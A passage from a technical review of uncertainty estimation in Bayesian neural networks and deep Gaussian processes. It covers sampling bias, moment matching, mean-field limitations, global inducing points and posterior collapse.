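This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downward, so an underestimate of the density lowers the log by more than an equal overestimate raises it. At 0.9, the variance of p_s is 0.48 and p² is 0.44, so the bias is about 0.55/S nats (units of the natural logarithm). Averaging the log over every possible draw gives the exact bias:

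| Samples | Bias from the formula | Exact bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.0055 | 0.0056 |

The formula fails for very small S because two of the four paths assign almost no probability to an outcome of 0.9, and a single draw picks one of those two paths half the time.

*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) contains the same derivation for the log evidence and treats the bias as negligible because it shrinks as 1/S, while the random error shrinks only as 1/√S. That is reasonable for a single log density. With 100 samples, the random error in the log density at 0.9 is about 0.10, nearly twenty times the bias. But a test log-likelihood averages over many outcomes. If the program draws fresh samples for each of 1,000 similar outcomes, the random error in the average falls to about 0.003, while the bias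 is still 0.0056. *PACOH* (2020) notes the same bias for Bayesian neural networks and shows that it disappears as the number of samples grows.

Test log-likelihoods computed with different numbers of samples are therefore not strictly comparable, and the bias is larger for models whose samples disagree more. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) describes a correction, due to Nowozin, for estimates of the log evidence. It multiplies the log of the full average by S, then subtracts S − 1 times the mean of the logs of the averages that leave out each sample in turn. A bias of c/S adds c to both terms, so it cancels. The corrected estimate varies more and is no longer guaranteed to be too low on average.

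Extra samples don't help if the score isn't the mixture's NLL. *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026) uses 500 posterior samples but defines the NLL as the average of the negative log-likelihoods under each sample. Like the figure in the GPyTorch example, this average is only an upper bound on the mixture's NLL.

Too few samples also make the error bars too narrow. The variance between S sampled means is on average only (S − 1)/S of its true value, so it is a quarter too low with four samples and a tenth too low with ten. *SIKA-GP* (2026) reports a related effect in a one-dimensional regression, where deep Gaussian processes became less overconfident when trained with more samples. Better fitting may explain part of that improvement.

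### How many samples researchers use

In training, where noisy but unbiased gradients are good enough, Salimbeni and Deisenroth use a single sample, while the GPyTorch tutorial uses ten.

Researchers use more samples in prediction than in training because a prediction has no later steps to average out its noise. *Efficient Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates via Mini-Batch Latent MAP Estimation* runs DSVI with one sample in training and 100 in prediction. The Markov chain method in the same comparison, which draws from the posterior step by step, runs for 2,000 steps and keeps 500 draws. The coverage tests in *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) use 64 samples.

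For a neural network, 100 samples require 100 forward passes per prediction. A deep Gaussian process avoids a little of this repetition, because the first layer's mean and variance at x* are the same for every path and can be computed once. With 100 inducing points, each output of a later layer takes about 10,000 multiplications per path, or a million for 100 paths.

These demands limit the number of samples that is practical for large models. Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. The training method, IVON, fits an independent Gaussian to each weight with about as much compute as ordinary training. Accuracy was 80.97% both when Chen averaged eight samples and when he used a single pass with every weight set to its posterior mean. The ECE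 was 15.7 percentage points with ordinary training, 11.2 with the mean weights and 9.5 with eight samples, so most of the improvement in ECE came from the variational training and needed no sampling at prediction time.

With four samples or fewer, accuracy could be lower than with the mean weights. A single sampled network is usually worse than the mean network because every weight is noisy, and averaging only a few samples doesn't remove enough of the noise. The ECE kept falling as Chen added samples, but by less each time.

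### Running the samples in parallel

Samples are independent, so different processors can compute them at the same time. This shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. At prediction time the processors combine their results only once, at the end, but in training they must average their gradients at every step.

Özdemir and colleagues measured how long this takes in training. On a small image classifier, they increased the number of samples and the number of graphics processors together from 1 to 16, and the time per epoch stayed almost constant. On a weather model with over 200 million parameters, each processor could hold only two samples of one data item, and an epoch on one processor took about 40 hours. Efficiency stayed above 90% up to four processors and fell to 80% at eight. At 80% efficiency, an epoch with 16 samples takes about 50 hours on eight processors, compared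 with 320 hours on one. They did not train the weather models to convergence, so the test shows that the computation is feasible but does not show whether the forecasts are good.

For a fixed number of samples, the usual method of giving each processor different data produced a larger speed-up, because processors that share a minibatch must all load the same images. But processors sharing a minibatch could each crop and flip the images differently, and the classifier then learned more per epoch. Both methods took a similar time to reach a given accuracy. On a small electricity-forecasting network, communication took so much time that efficiency dropped sharply beyond four processors.

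Splitting the samples across processors can also change the training objective. If the loss is the log of an averaged prediction and each processor averages only its own samples, the loss moves towards an average of logs. This does not affect the lower bound, because its fit term is already an average of logs.

### One pass with means and variances

The alternative to sampling is a calculation that passes a mean and a variance through each unit instead of one random value.

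A layer of weights has simple rules if the weights and inputs are all independent. Let an output be a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where each input a has mean μₐ and variance σₐ², and each weight has mean μ and variance σ². The output's mean is the sum of the products μₐμ, and its variance is the sum over the inputs of

(σ² + μ²)σₐ² + σ²μₐ².

The nonlinearity needs a rule of its own. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. If its input is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, its output has mean

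m′ = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

and variance s²Φ(m/s) + m′(m − m′), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. An input with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. After a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the mean is still 0.40 and the variance is 0.47. A pass with the mean weights alone would give zero, because it ignores the half of the inputs that are positive.

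The program then treats each layer's output as Gaussian and repeats the calculation for the next layer. A sum of many units is often close to Gaussian, but a single unit after a ReLU is not, because half of its values in this example are exactly zero.

Many methods simplify further. One shortcut replaces the nonlinearity with its tangent line at the input's mean. For sin(x) with an input of mean 0 and variance 4, this gives an output variance of 4, while the true value is about 0.5. Another shortcut ignores the correlations between units. Suppose 100 hidden units all copy the same input, which has variance 1, and the output is their average. The output's variance is also 1, but treating the units as independent gives 0.01.

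### Exact moment matching

Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, avoid both shortcuts. They derive exact formulas for the means, variances and covariances of a layer's outputs for five nonlinearities, including ReLU, when the layer's input is any Gaussian. Their method also covers residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output. It treats each hidden layer as Gaussian, so the result is exact for one hidden layer with fixed weights but approximate for several. They prove that, for smooth nonlinearities and small input variances, halving the variance cuts the method's error to about a quarter, but generally only halves the error of the straight-line shortcut.

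Their main test passed uncertain inputs through 36 random networks with fixed weights, some with five hidden layers and some with 20. The reference was the Gaussian with the mean and variance of 65,536 evenly spread samples, and the score was the KL divergence from that reference. With large input variance, the median ratio of the straight-line method's divergence to theirs was 340. For two versions of the unscented transform, which passes a few chosen points through the network, it was 33 and 2,000. (Deep sigma point processes learn such points from data.)

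A Bayesian network also has uncertain weights, and the product of a random weight and a random input is not Gaussian. Kuang and Lin tested this case on networks with one hidden layer, fitted to 11 regression datasets. They used a million weight samples per test input as the reference. Their method's error, measured by KL divergence, was about a tenth of that of a 2024 method that approximates the covariances with a truncated series.

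In timings on two kinds of random network, moment matching took 88 and 24 milliseconds, while drawing 65,536 samples took 1.79 and 0.88 seconds. If sampling time is proportional to the number of samples, moment matching takes as long as drawing roughly 3,200 samples on the first kind and 1,800 on the second. Sampling would therefore be faster for a user who needs only 100 samples. The computation required for moment matching also grows with the cube of a layer's width, while that for a forward pass grows with the square.

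The largest loss comes from discarding the mixture's shape. Even perfect moment matching would reduce the four-path example to the single Gaussian that peaks in the mixture's trough. For outcomes drawn from the mixture, the Gaussian's log-likelihood averages 0.31 nats below the mixture's, and more computation would not recover this loss. Kuang and Lin's KL scores omit it because their reference is also a Gaussian.

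If the approximate distribution in one layer has the wrong shape, the next layer's mean can also be wrong. In one example, a hidden unit equals 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the output switches on only if the unit exceeds 3, which never happens. Moment matching treats the unit as Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, which gives the output a 2.3% chance of switching on.

### Variance propagation in large networks

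Kuang and Lin have no formula for softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Transformers, the networks behind language models, use softmax in every layer to decide how much weight each part of the input gets. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, make variance propagation work there with further approximations. Their method, calibrated variance propagation (CVP), works as follows:

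1. Apply the independent-weights rule to each weight layer and the exact formulas to each nonlinearity.
2. At a normalisation layer, which divides a layer's values by their standard deviation, use the expected variance of the values instead of the variance of their means. If the means have variance 1 across a wide layer and each value has an uncertainty of variance 1, the layer divides by √2 instead of 1.
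3. Compute the attention weights, the softmax outputs inside the network, from the means alone and treat them as certain.
4. Multiply the variances at key layers by factors fitted to held-out data.
5. Draw samples of the final scores, convert each to probabilities and average them.

The method still samples in step 5, but only at the last layer, where sampling takes almost no compute. A full prediction takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one. The table gives results for a model that answers questions about images. "Share answered" is the largest share of questions the model can answer with an error rate of at most 1%, taking its most confident answers first.

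| Method | Relative time | Accuracy | Share answered | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 1.0 | 69.2% | 13.3% | 7.7 |
| 2 samples | 2.0 | 68.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| 4 samples | 4.0 | 68.6% | 15.7% | 2.1 |
| Straight-line propagation (2025) | 2.0 | 69.2% | 13.3% | 7.7 |
| CVP | 2.2 | 69.3% | 17.4% | 3.7 |

CVP is best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but even two samples give better calibrated probabilities than CVP does. The tabulated comparisons stop at four samples, so they don't show how CVP compares with eight or more. Chen found that sampling in this low range could do worse than using the mean weights.

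Much of CVP's performance comes from the fitted factors. Averaged over six benchmarks, replacing the per-layer factors with a single one at the output removed CVP's advantage over the 2025 method on the area under the risk curve, a measure of how well confidence ranks the answers. Some of the factors are extreme, above 100 for the final scores of one model and below 0.1 for another. With corrections this strong, the variances depend as much on the held-out data as on the posterior.

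CVP also drops all correlations between units, and the example of 100 copied inputs shows that these can matter a great deal. Wieczorek and colleagues estimate that keeping them in a transformer would take 1,000 to 100,000 times the memory of an ordinary pass. They tested only models that classify or choose an answer, and left text generation to future work.

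## What is lost when parts of the posterior are treated as independent?

Suppose the data fix the product of two weights, w₁w₂, near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and leave the weights otherwise free. In the exact posterior, w₁ can range widely as long as w₂ stays near 1/w₁. For example, w₁ can be 0.5 if w₂ is near 2, or 2 if w₂ is near 0.5. Independent Gaussians cannot represent this dependence. When both are centred at 1, the variance of the product is about twice the variance of each weight, so each weight needs a standard deviation of about 0.07 to give the product one of 0.1. Maximising the lower bound gives a slightly looser fit, with standard deviations of about 0.1 for each weight and 0.14 for the product. Both fits give almost no probability to weights near 0.5 or 2.

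The loss shows up only in predictions that depend on more than the product of the weights. The network f(x) = w₂ tanh(w₁x) from the first section is an example. Near x = 0 its output is about w₁w₂x, so measurements there determine only the product. At x = 10 the tanh is almost exactly 1 for all of these weights, so the output is almost exactly w₂. There the dependent posterior predicts values from about 0.5 to 2, while the independent one predicts 1 give or take 0.1.

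Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) argue in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* that if the weights vary independently, any variation that widens the predictions away from the data also disturbs the fit at the data. A posterior can therefore fit the data well and have wide error bars elsewhere only if a change in one weight offsets a change in another.

The error can also affect the prior when one chooses its parameters by maximising the lower bound on the evidence. In a linear regression on 12 bump-shaped features, Ober found that a Gaussian posterior with a full covariance matrix recovers the exact posterior and the correct prior standard deviation of 0.155. Independent Gaussians give a looser bound and a prior standard deviation of 0.092.

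### Certainty between two clusters

Suppose a chemist has measured small and large compounds but none of medium size. The error bars should be wider for medium-sized compounds, and researchers call this widening in-between uncertainty. Foong and colleagues proved two limits on it for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

Theorem 1 covers independent Gaussian weights. Take two inputs p and q whose connecting line passes through the origin, and a point r on that line that is closer to the origin than both. Then

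Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q).

The same bound holds if the line is perpendicular to the plane where one input variable is zero and crosses it, and r is closer to that plane than p and q are. If there are clusters at −1 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1 at each, the standard deviation between them can be at most √0.02 ≈ 0.14.

Theorem 2 shows that, for Monte Carlo dropout with no inputs dropped, the variance is a convex function of the input, so it never exceeds the larger of its two endpoint values along any line segment. In the same example, the standard deviation in the gap is at most 0.1.

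A function with three parameters shows what goes wrong:

f(x) = b + w ReLU(x) + v ReLU(−x).

The function equals b at x = 0, b + w at x = 1 and b + v at x = −1. If the parameters are independent, the variance at x = 1 is Var(b) + Var(w), which cannot be smaller than the variance at x = 0. If instead w and v always equal −b, the function is zero at x = −1 and x = 1 for every b, while its value at x = 0 can be as uncertain as the prior allows.

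The proof for a whole network starts from the law of total variance. Let θ stand for the first layer's weights. Then

Var f(x) = E[Var(f(x)|θ)] + Var(E[f(x)|θ]).

Once θ is fixed, the output is a weighted sum of ReLU units plus a bias. The output weights are independent, so the variance inside the first term is

Var(w₁) ReLU(a₁(x))² + Var(w₂) ReLU(a₂(x))² + … + Var(b),

where each aᵢ is a linear function of x. The square of a ReLU of a linear function is flat at zero and then rises as a parabola, which makes it convex. A sum of convex functions with positive weights is convex, and so is an average of them. Under dropout with all inputs kept, θ is not random, so the second term is zero and the proof of Theorem 2 is complete. For Gaussian weights the second term is a sum of the variances of the single units. It isn't convex, but Foong and colleagues show that it is restricted enough to give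 the bound in Theorem 1. Correlated output weights would add cross terms such as 2 Cov(w₁, w₂) ReLU(a₁) ReLU(a₂), which can be negative at the data and cancel the rest.

Both theorems concern the family of distributions, so they hold regardless of the optimiser or prior. Foong and colleagues confirmed this by fitting the variance of a 50-unit network directly to a target curve with a bump in the middle, instead of maximising the lower bound. Both families fell short of the target near the origin and overshot it further out.

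Foong and colleagues tested whether the exact posterior has the same limitation, since even exact Bayesian linear regression has a convex variance. They fitted 50-unit networks to two clusters of points in a plane and compared four methods. The two references were HMC and the infinite-width limit of the network, a Gaussian process with a closed-form posterior. Their predictions were almost indistinguishable, and both were much less certain in the gap between the clusters than at the data. Independent Gaussians and dropout were as confident in the gap as at the data, so the failure comes from the approximation rather than the model.

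### What the missing uncertainty costs

Foong and colleagues then tested active learning, in which a model chooses which examples to label next, on a ship-propulsion dataset with 14 inputs and 11,934 points. Each model started with five random points and added 50 more one at a time, each time choosing the point with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the RMSE on held-out data. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, so always predicting the average would give an RMSE of about 1.

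| Method | One hidden layer, chosen points | One hidden layer, random points | Four hidden layers, chosen points | Four hidden layers, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Independent Gaussian weights | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing points by uncertainty cut the error to about a third with exact inference, but made it six times larger with one hidden layer and independent weights. The data form clusters at various distances from the origin, and the network with independent weights chose no points from the clusters nearest the origin. Dropout failed partly because its uncertainty did not fall at clusters it had already sampled heavily. With four hidden layers, choosing points by uncertainty did little harm under either approximation, but it brought no gain.

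Standard benchmarks miss the problem because they pick test points at random, so these lie among the training points. The 2019 workshop paper that introduced in-between uncertainty made the UCI benchmarks harder by sorting the data by each input variable in turn and holding out the middle third for testing. Independent Gaussians did well on the ordinary splits. On the new splits of two datasets, energy and naval, they did about as badly as a network with a single setting of the weights, which scored dozens or hundreds of nats per test point worse than the best method.

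The best method was linearised Laplace, a technique from the early 1990s. It trains the network as usual, fits a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to the curvature of the posterior at the trained weights, and then treats the network as linear in its weights when predicting. It did well on both kinds of split, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of weights.

### Whether depth repairs the damage

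As an earlier section noted, networks with two hidden layers and independent weights can match any continuous mean and variance function. Foong and colleagues prove this (their Theorem 3) with a simple construction. Let one unit of the second hidden layer compute the desired mean g(x), up to a constant that the output bias restores, and let another compute √h(x), where h is the desired variance. Give the first an output weight of almost exactly 1. Give the second an output weight w with mean 0 and variance 1. If all the other weights are nearly fixed, the output is

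f(x) ≈ g(x) + w√h(x),

which has mean g(x) and variance h(x). For the chemist's gap, the second unit would compute 0.1 at the clusters and, say, 1 between them.

All the uncertainty in this construction comes from one weight, so the outputs at any two inputs are perfectly correlated. The construction also needs almost all weights to be nearly fixed, which the KL term penalises. A weight whose standard deviation is a hundredth of the prior's adds at least 4.1 nats to the KL term, so 2,500 such weights, the number between two layers of 50 units, add more than 10,000 nats.

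This penalty may explain why fitting does not find such solutions. For networks of different depths, Foong and colleagues divided the standard deviation under the infinite-width Gaussian process by that under the fitted posterior, at 300 points along the line through the two clusters. A ratio above 1 means overconfidence. In the gap, independent Gaussians and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of ten, and adding layers did not help. They also started the optimiser from a posterior that already had the right error bars. Maximising the bound from there removed the extra uncertainty in the gap, so the objective was at least partly responsible for the overconfidence.

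Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, are more optimistic about depth, because multiplying layers of independent weights produces correlations. For example, in a linear network where one hidden unit receives its input through a weight u and feeds two outputs through weights v₁ and v₂, the overall coefficients are uv₁ and uv₂. These can be correlated even if u, v₁ and v₂ are independent, because both contain u. If all three weights have mean 1 and u has variance 0.25, the covariance of the coefficients is 0.25.

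Farquhar and colleagues prove that three layers of independent weights can make every pair of coefficients correlated and can reproduce the matrix-variate Gaussian, a common posterior for a single layer with correlated weights. They do not show that every covariance is reachable. They also strengthen Theorem 3 by showing that, with two hidden layers and enough width, independent weights can match the whole predictive distribution at each input. They acknowledge that such a solution might have a very low ELBO and that variational inference might not find it.

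For their most direct evidence, they used HMC to sample the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights on a two-class toy problem. They varied the depth, making the layers narrower as they added more. They then fitted one peak of each posterior twice, once with a full-covariance Gaussian and once with a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent. The independent fit was much worse in shallow networks, but the gap shrank quickly with depth and almost disappeared. The comparison covers only one peak per network, and at some of the greater depths the samples for ReLU networks were less reliable, with test accuracy below 95% instead of 99%.

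Farquhar and colleagues collected published results for large networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The method SWAG fits a Gaussian to weights collected along a training run.

| Network | Method | Weights | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOGN | independent | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC | correlated | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
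| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | independent | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | correlated | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | independent | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | correlated | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

They describe the differences as marginal. That is fair for accuracy and roughly fair for NLL, but within SWAG, assuming independence at least doubles the calibration error. Independent weights do better in the ResNet-18 rows, but VOGN and Noisy K-FAC are different training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correlations.

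Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, responds to Foong and colleagues that their Theorem 1 applies only to regression and only to certain lines, and that shifting the data can violate its conditions. In one dimension, for example, it does not apply to clusters at 1 and 3, because the origin does not lie between them. The theorem also weakens in higher dimensions. The variance at a general point in a ten-dimensional box is bounded only by the sum of the variances at the box's 1,024 corners, so it could be 1,024 times their average. Farquhar also notes that the largest experiment of Foong and colleagues used 55 training points.

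These objections limit the theorem, but they do not explain the overconfidence that Foong and colleagues measured in deeper networks, which the theorem does not cover. Farquhar's counterexample is a three-layer network with 100 units per layer, fitted to 1,500 points from a sine wave with a gap. Its error bars widened in the gap, though less than those from HMC. Farquhar had tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to balance the prior against the data, so the experiment shows that a suitable temperature exists, but not that optimizing the plain lower bound gives the same result.

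Farquhar examined public HMC samples from two larger networks, a text classifier and an image classifier. Weights in the text classifier and in the image classifier's early layers were mostly uncorrelated, but weights in the image classifier's middle and later layers were more correlated. Some of that correlation could be estimation error, because there were only 150 samples per chain for layers of up to 1,000 weights.

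The two groups disagree mostly about which test matters. Foong and colleagues looked at the width of the predictions where there are no data. Farquhar and colleagues looked mainly at distances between weight distributions and at average scores on test data that resemble the training data. Those scores hardly depend on the predictions in gaps between the data. For a small regression with such gaps, the evidence is against independent weights at every depth tested. For large classifiers, independence reduces accuracy only slightly. It need not prevent better calibration either, since Chen's language model had an independent Gaussian on each weight and was still better calibrated than after ordinary training. No one in this exchange measured whether a large network's uncertainty is right on inputs unlike its training data.

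### Layers that have to agree

DSVI treats the functions in different layers of a deep Gaussian process as independent. *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes* illustrates the consequence with a three-layer model in which each layer is either f(x) = x or f(x) = −x. If the whole model must return its input unchanged to fit the data, either no layer flips the sign or exactly two do, which gives four possible combinations. In the exact posterior, each layer is equally likely to be x or −x, but any two layers determine the third. If the layers kept these probabilities but were independent, half of the draws would have the wrong sign. The only independent posterior that always fits the data gives each layer one fixed function.

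Compositional uncertainty is the paper's term for the lost spread over the different ways the layers could combine to give the same result. The argument extends to smooth functions. If the first layer's output has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the second layer's mean has a slope of 2 and is independent of the first layer, the final output has a standard deviation of at least about 0.6. If the measurements are accurate to 0.05, the first layer's standard deviation has to shrink to about 0.025. Extra variance in the input can reduce the variance of the output, but only when the inducing points are far from the inputs, and the model fits badly in that case anyway.

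The paper reports ten trials of fitting two-layer models to a small noiseless dataset. With DSVI, which treats the layers as independent, the variance at x = 0 was 0.000002 for the first layer's function and 0.0001 for the second's. A posterior that linked the layers raised these to 0.0022 and 0.050, and raised the average lower bound from 13.4 to 36.3. Both posteriors fitted the data, so someone who only needs the final prediction might not notice the difference.

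The difference matters when each layer represents something specific. In a model of a heartbeat recording, the first layer stretched or compressed time and the second described the shape of the beat. Many pairs of time-warp and shape explain the recording equally well. The posterior that treated the layers as independent put nearly all its probability on one pair, while the posterior that linked them spread it over a wide range of pairs.

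### One Gaussian across all the layers

One remedy is a single Gaussian over the inducing values of every layer, with covariances between layers. DSVI's sampling scheme relies on averaging over each layer's inducing values separately, which the covariances prevent. Lindinger, Reeb and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Mean-Field*, proved that exact averaging is still possible if each layer's distribution at a data point depends on the sampled values in all the layers below. The mean for layer l becomes

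μˡ + C A⁻¹ (f − μ),

where f holds the sampled values in the earlier layers, μ their means, A their covariance matrix and C their covariance with layer l.

This formula lets one layer compensate for another. Suppose the first layer's value has variance 0.04, the second layer has slope 2, and the covariance between the first layer's value and the second layer's function is −0.08. A draw 0.2 above the first layer's mean raises the second layer's output by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The formula's correction is (−0.08/0.04) × 0.2 = −0.4, which cancels the rise.

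For a model with two hidden layers of five Gaussian processes each, one output process and 128 inducing points per process, the full covariance matrix has about 2 million entries, compared with 180,000 without coupling. Ordinary optimisers also tended to get stuck when fitting the full matrix. Lindinger and colleagues noticed that most of the large covariances in a fitted model were between processes at the same position in different hidden layers, or between a hidden process and the output. Keeping only these couplings between processes leaves 510,000 entries. A training step then took about twice as long as with independent layers, and a third as long as with the full matrix.

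On eight UCI datasets with random test points, this reduced version and independent layers performed about equally. Lindinger and colleagues then sorted each dataset along a random direction, trained on one half and tested on the other, so that the test points were unlike the training points. On five of the eight datasets, the coupled posterior gave a higher log-likelihood than independent layers for more than half of the test points, from 55% on boston to 73% on energy. On kin8nm it did so for only 36%.

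A count of wins ignores their size, which matters because an overconfident model can win by a small margin on most points, where its narrow prediction happens to be right, and lose by a large margin on the rest. The kin8nm dataset is an example. Lindinger and colleagues compared predicted variances with actual squared errors on it and found that, far from the training data, the independent posterior's errors exceeded its predicted variances, while the coupled posterior's variances were more accurate.

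A joint Gaussian has one peak, so it cannot represent the sign-flipping example, in which four separate combinations fit the data.

### Global inducing points

Ober and Aitchison avoid this restriction by fitting each layer given the sampled weights of the layers before it. They start with the last layer of a regression network. When the earlier weights are fixed, this layer is a Bayesian linear regression from the hidden features to the outcomes, and its exact posterior is Gaussian. They show that using this conditional posterior gives the highest possible bound for any distribution over the earlier weights.

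In the two-weight example, suppose w₂ has a prior N(0, 1) and the data consist of one observation of w₁w₂, equal to 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Given w₁, the posterior precision (one over the variance) of w₂ is 1 + 100w₁², and its mean is 100w₁ divided by that precision. A draw of w₁ = 0.5 gives w₂ a mean of 1.92 and a standard deviation of 0.20, while a draw of w₁ = 2 gives a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The product w₁w₂ has a standard deviation of about 0.1 in both cases, so w₁ can vary widely.

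Two obstacles prevent anyone from using this regression in every layer. Passing the whole training set through the network at each step is too expensive, and the hidden layers have no observed outcomes to regress on. Ober and Aitchison replace the training inputs with M learned inputs, the global inducing points, and replace the missing outcomes with learned pseudo-outputs. Each layer has its own pseudo-outputs and precisions, which set how closely the layer must match them. One training step then runs as follows:

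1. Start with the inducing inputs and a minibatch of real inputs.
2. At the current layer, run a Bayesian linear regression from the inducing features to that layer's pseudo-outputs. The result is a Gaussian over the layer's weights.
3. Draw the weights from this Gaussian, and add log p(W) − log q(W) to the bound.
4. Pass both the inducing points and the real data through the layer with the drawn weights.
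5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer, and add the log-likelihood of the minibatch, scaled up to the full dataset.

Step 4 makes the layers dependent. A different draw in the first layer changes the inducing features, so the regression in the second layer gives different weights. Each layer is Gaussian given the ones before it, but the joint distribution over all the weights is not. If the inducing inputs are the training inputs and the last layer's pseudo-outputs and precisions match the real outcomes and noise, the last layer's posterior is exactly optimal.

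For a deep Gaussian process, a regression with kernels replaces the linear regression, and each layer's sampled inducing values become the next layer's inducing inputs. DSVI instead learns separate inducing inputs for each layer, which Ober and Aitchison call local inducing points. The linked posterior in *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes* also passed its inducing points from layer to layer, but it drew the values in each layer independently. Ober and Aitchison show that under this posterior, only functions in adjacent layers depend on each other.

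### How global inducing points performed

In their first test, Ober and Aitchison fitted networks with two hidden layers of 50 units to 40 points from a noisy cubic curve. The inputs lay between −4 and −2 or between 2 and 4, leaving a gap in the middle. Global inducing points came closest to HMC and had wide error bars in the gap. Independent weights and local inducing points fitted the data but gave unreasonable error bars. The test suits global inducing points because it used 100 inducing points for 40 data points.

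The second test isolated the effect of depth. The data came from a linear function of five inputs, and the networks were linear too, so extra layers added nothing useful. With independent weights or local inducing points, the bound fell rapidly as the networks became deeper and wider. With global inducing points in the last layer, it fell much more slowly with depth and improved with width. This was true even when the earlier weights were random draws from the prior, because the last layer's regression could adapt to the features each draw produced, while a last layer independent of the draws would have to work with all of them.

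On the five smallest UCI datasets, global inducing points gave a better bound than independent weights or DSVI in almost every case. They did not always give a better test log-likelihood, and DSVI was occasionally ahead by a very small margin. Ober and Aitchison attribute this to the model being wrong for the data, in which case a closer approximation to its posterior need not predict better.

The largest test used a convolutional network with 32 channels per layer and 500 inducing images on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The bound is per training image, and the times are per epoch on the simpler MNIST images.

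| Posterior | Accuracy | Test log-likelihood | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent weights | 80.27% | −0.58 | −1.06 | 19 s |
| Local inducing points | 78.96% | −0.62 | −0.84 | 33 s |
| Independent weights, global points in the last layer | 83.33% | −0.49 | −0.91 | 25 s |
| Global inducing points in every layer | 86.70% | −0.40 | −0.68 | 65 s |

Making only the last layer depend on the others raised accuracy by three points and took about a third more time. The full method raised it by another three points but took more than triple the original time. Stochastic gradient sampling had reached about 88%, but with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Local inducing points had a better bound than independent weights but predicted slightly worse, so here too a tighter bound did not guarantee better predictions.

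Ober and Aitchison also tried the larger ResNet-18, with data augmentation and the KL term scaled down to a twentieth. Independent weights reached 87.52%, and global points in the last layer raised this to 92.41%. They could not scale the full method to this network's wide layers, because the computation for the regression in step 2 grows with the cube of the number of features. With 3 × 3 filters, a layer with 512 input channels has 4,608 features, against 288 for one with 32, so inverting its matrix takes about 4,000 times as much computation.

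## Why does fitting sometimes explain the data as noise?

Treating parts of the posterior as independent mostly makes error bars too narrow, but variational fitting can also make them too wide by producing a model that has learned nothing. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the variational posterior returns to the prior, the KL term falls to zero, and the noise variance grows until it accounts for all the variation in the outcomes. A chemist whose model had collapsed would get the same prediction and the same wide interval for every compound.

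A model that ignores its input can still have good coverage, so the clearer signs that it has explained the data as noise are a KL term near zero, a noise variance near the variance of the outcomes, and an RMSE no better than from always predicting the average.

### How the bound allows it

In DSVI's bound, the fit term for a data point is log N(y; μ, σ²) − v/(2σ²), where μ and v are the mean and variance of the function at that point. Setting its derivative with respect to the noise variance to zero gives the best σ² for the current fit:

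σ² = average of (y − μ)² + average of v.

If q equals the prior, with mean 0 and kernel variance 1, and the outcomes are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is σ² = 1 + 1 = 2. If the kernel variance then shrinks to zero, σ² falls to 1 and the bound is −1.42 nats per data point.

A model that explained 90% of the variance and was nearly certain of its function would have a noise variance of 0.1. Its fit term would be higher than the collapsed model's by ½ log 10 = 1.15 nats per point, or 345 nats for 300 points. Collapse is therefore the best solution only when every useful fit has a KL term larger than this gain. More often it is a poor local maximum where the optimiser gets stuck.

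### The older explanation: deep priors go flat

Researchers long attributed the difficulty of training deep Gaussian processes to their prior. In 2014, Duvenaud and colleagues analysed very deep compositions of zero-mean Gaussian processes. According to *State-space deep Gaussian processes with applications* (2021), they found that functions sampled from these compositions are very likely to be flat, with sudden jumps.

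The chain rule explains both features. The slope of a composition is the product of its layers' slopes. With a squared exponential kernel and s = ℓ = 1, each layer's slope at a point is an independent standard Gaussian. The geometric mean of its absolute value is 0.53, so the typical slope is 0.28 after two layers, 0.04 after five and 0.002 after ten. The average squared slope is still 1, so the few steep places must be extremely steep.

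With several inputs, the slope becomes a Jacobian matrix, and the product of these matrices responds to input changes in fewer and fewer directions as layers are added. *Characterizing Deep Gaussian Processes via Nonlinear Recurrence Systems* (2020) describes this as a loss of degrees of freedom in the deep layers. Once a layer gives two inputs the same output, every later layer does too.

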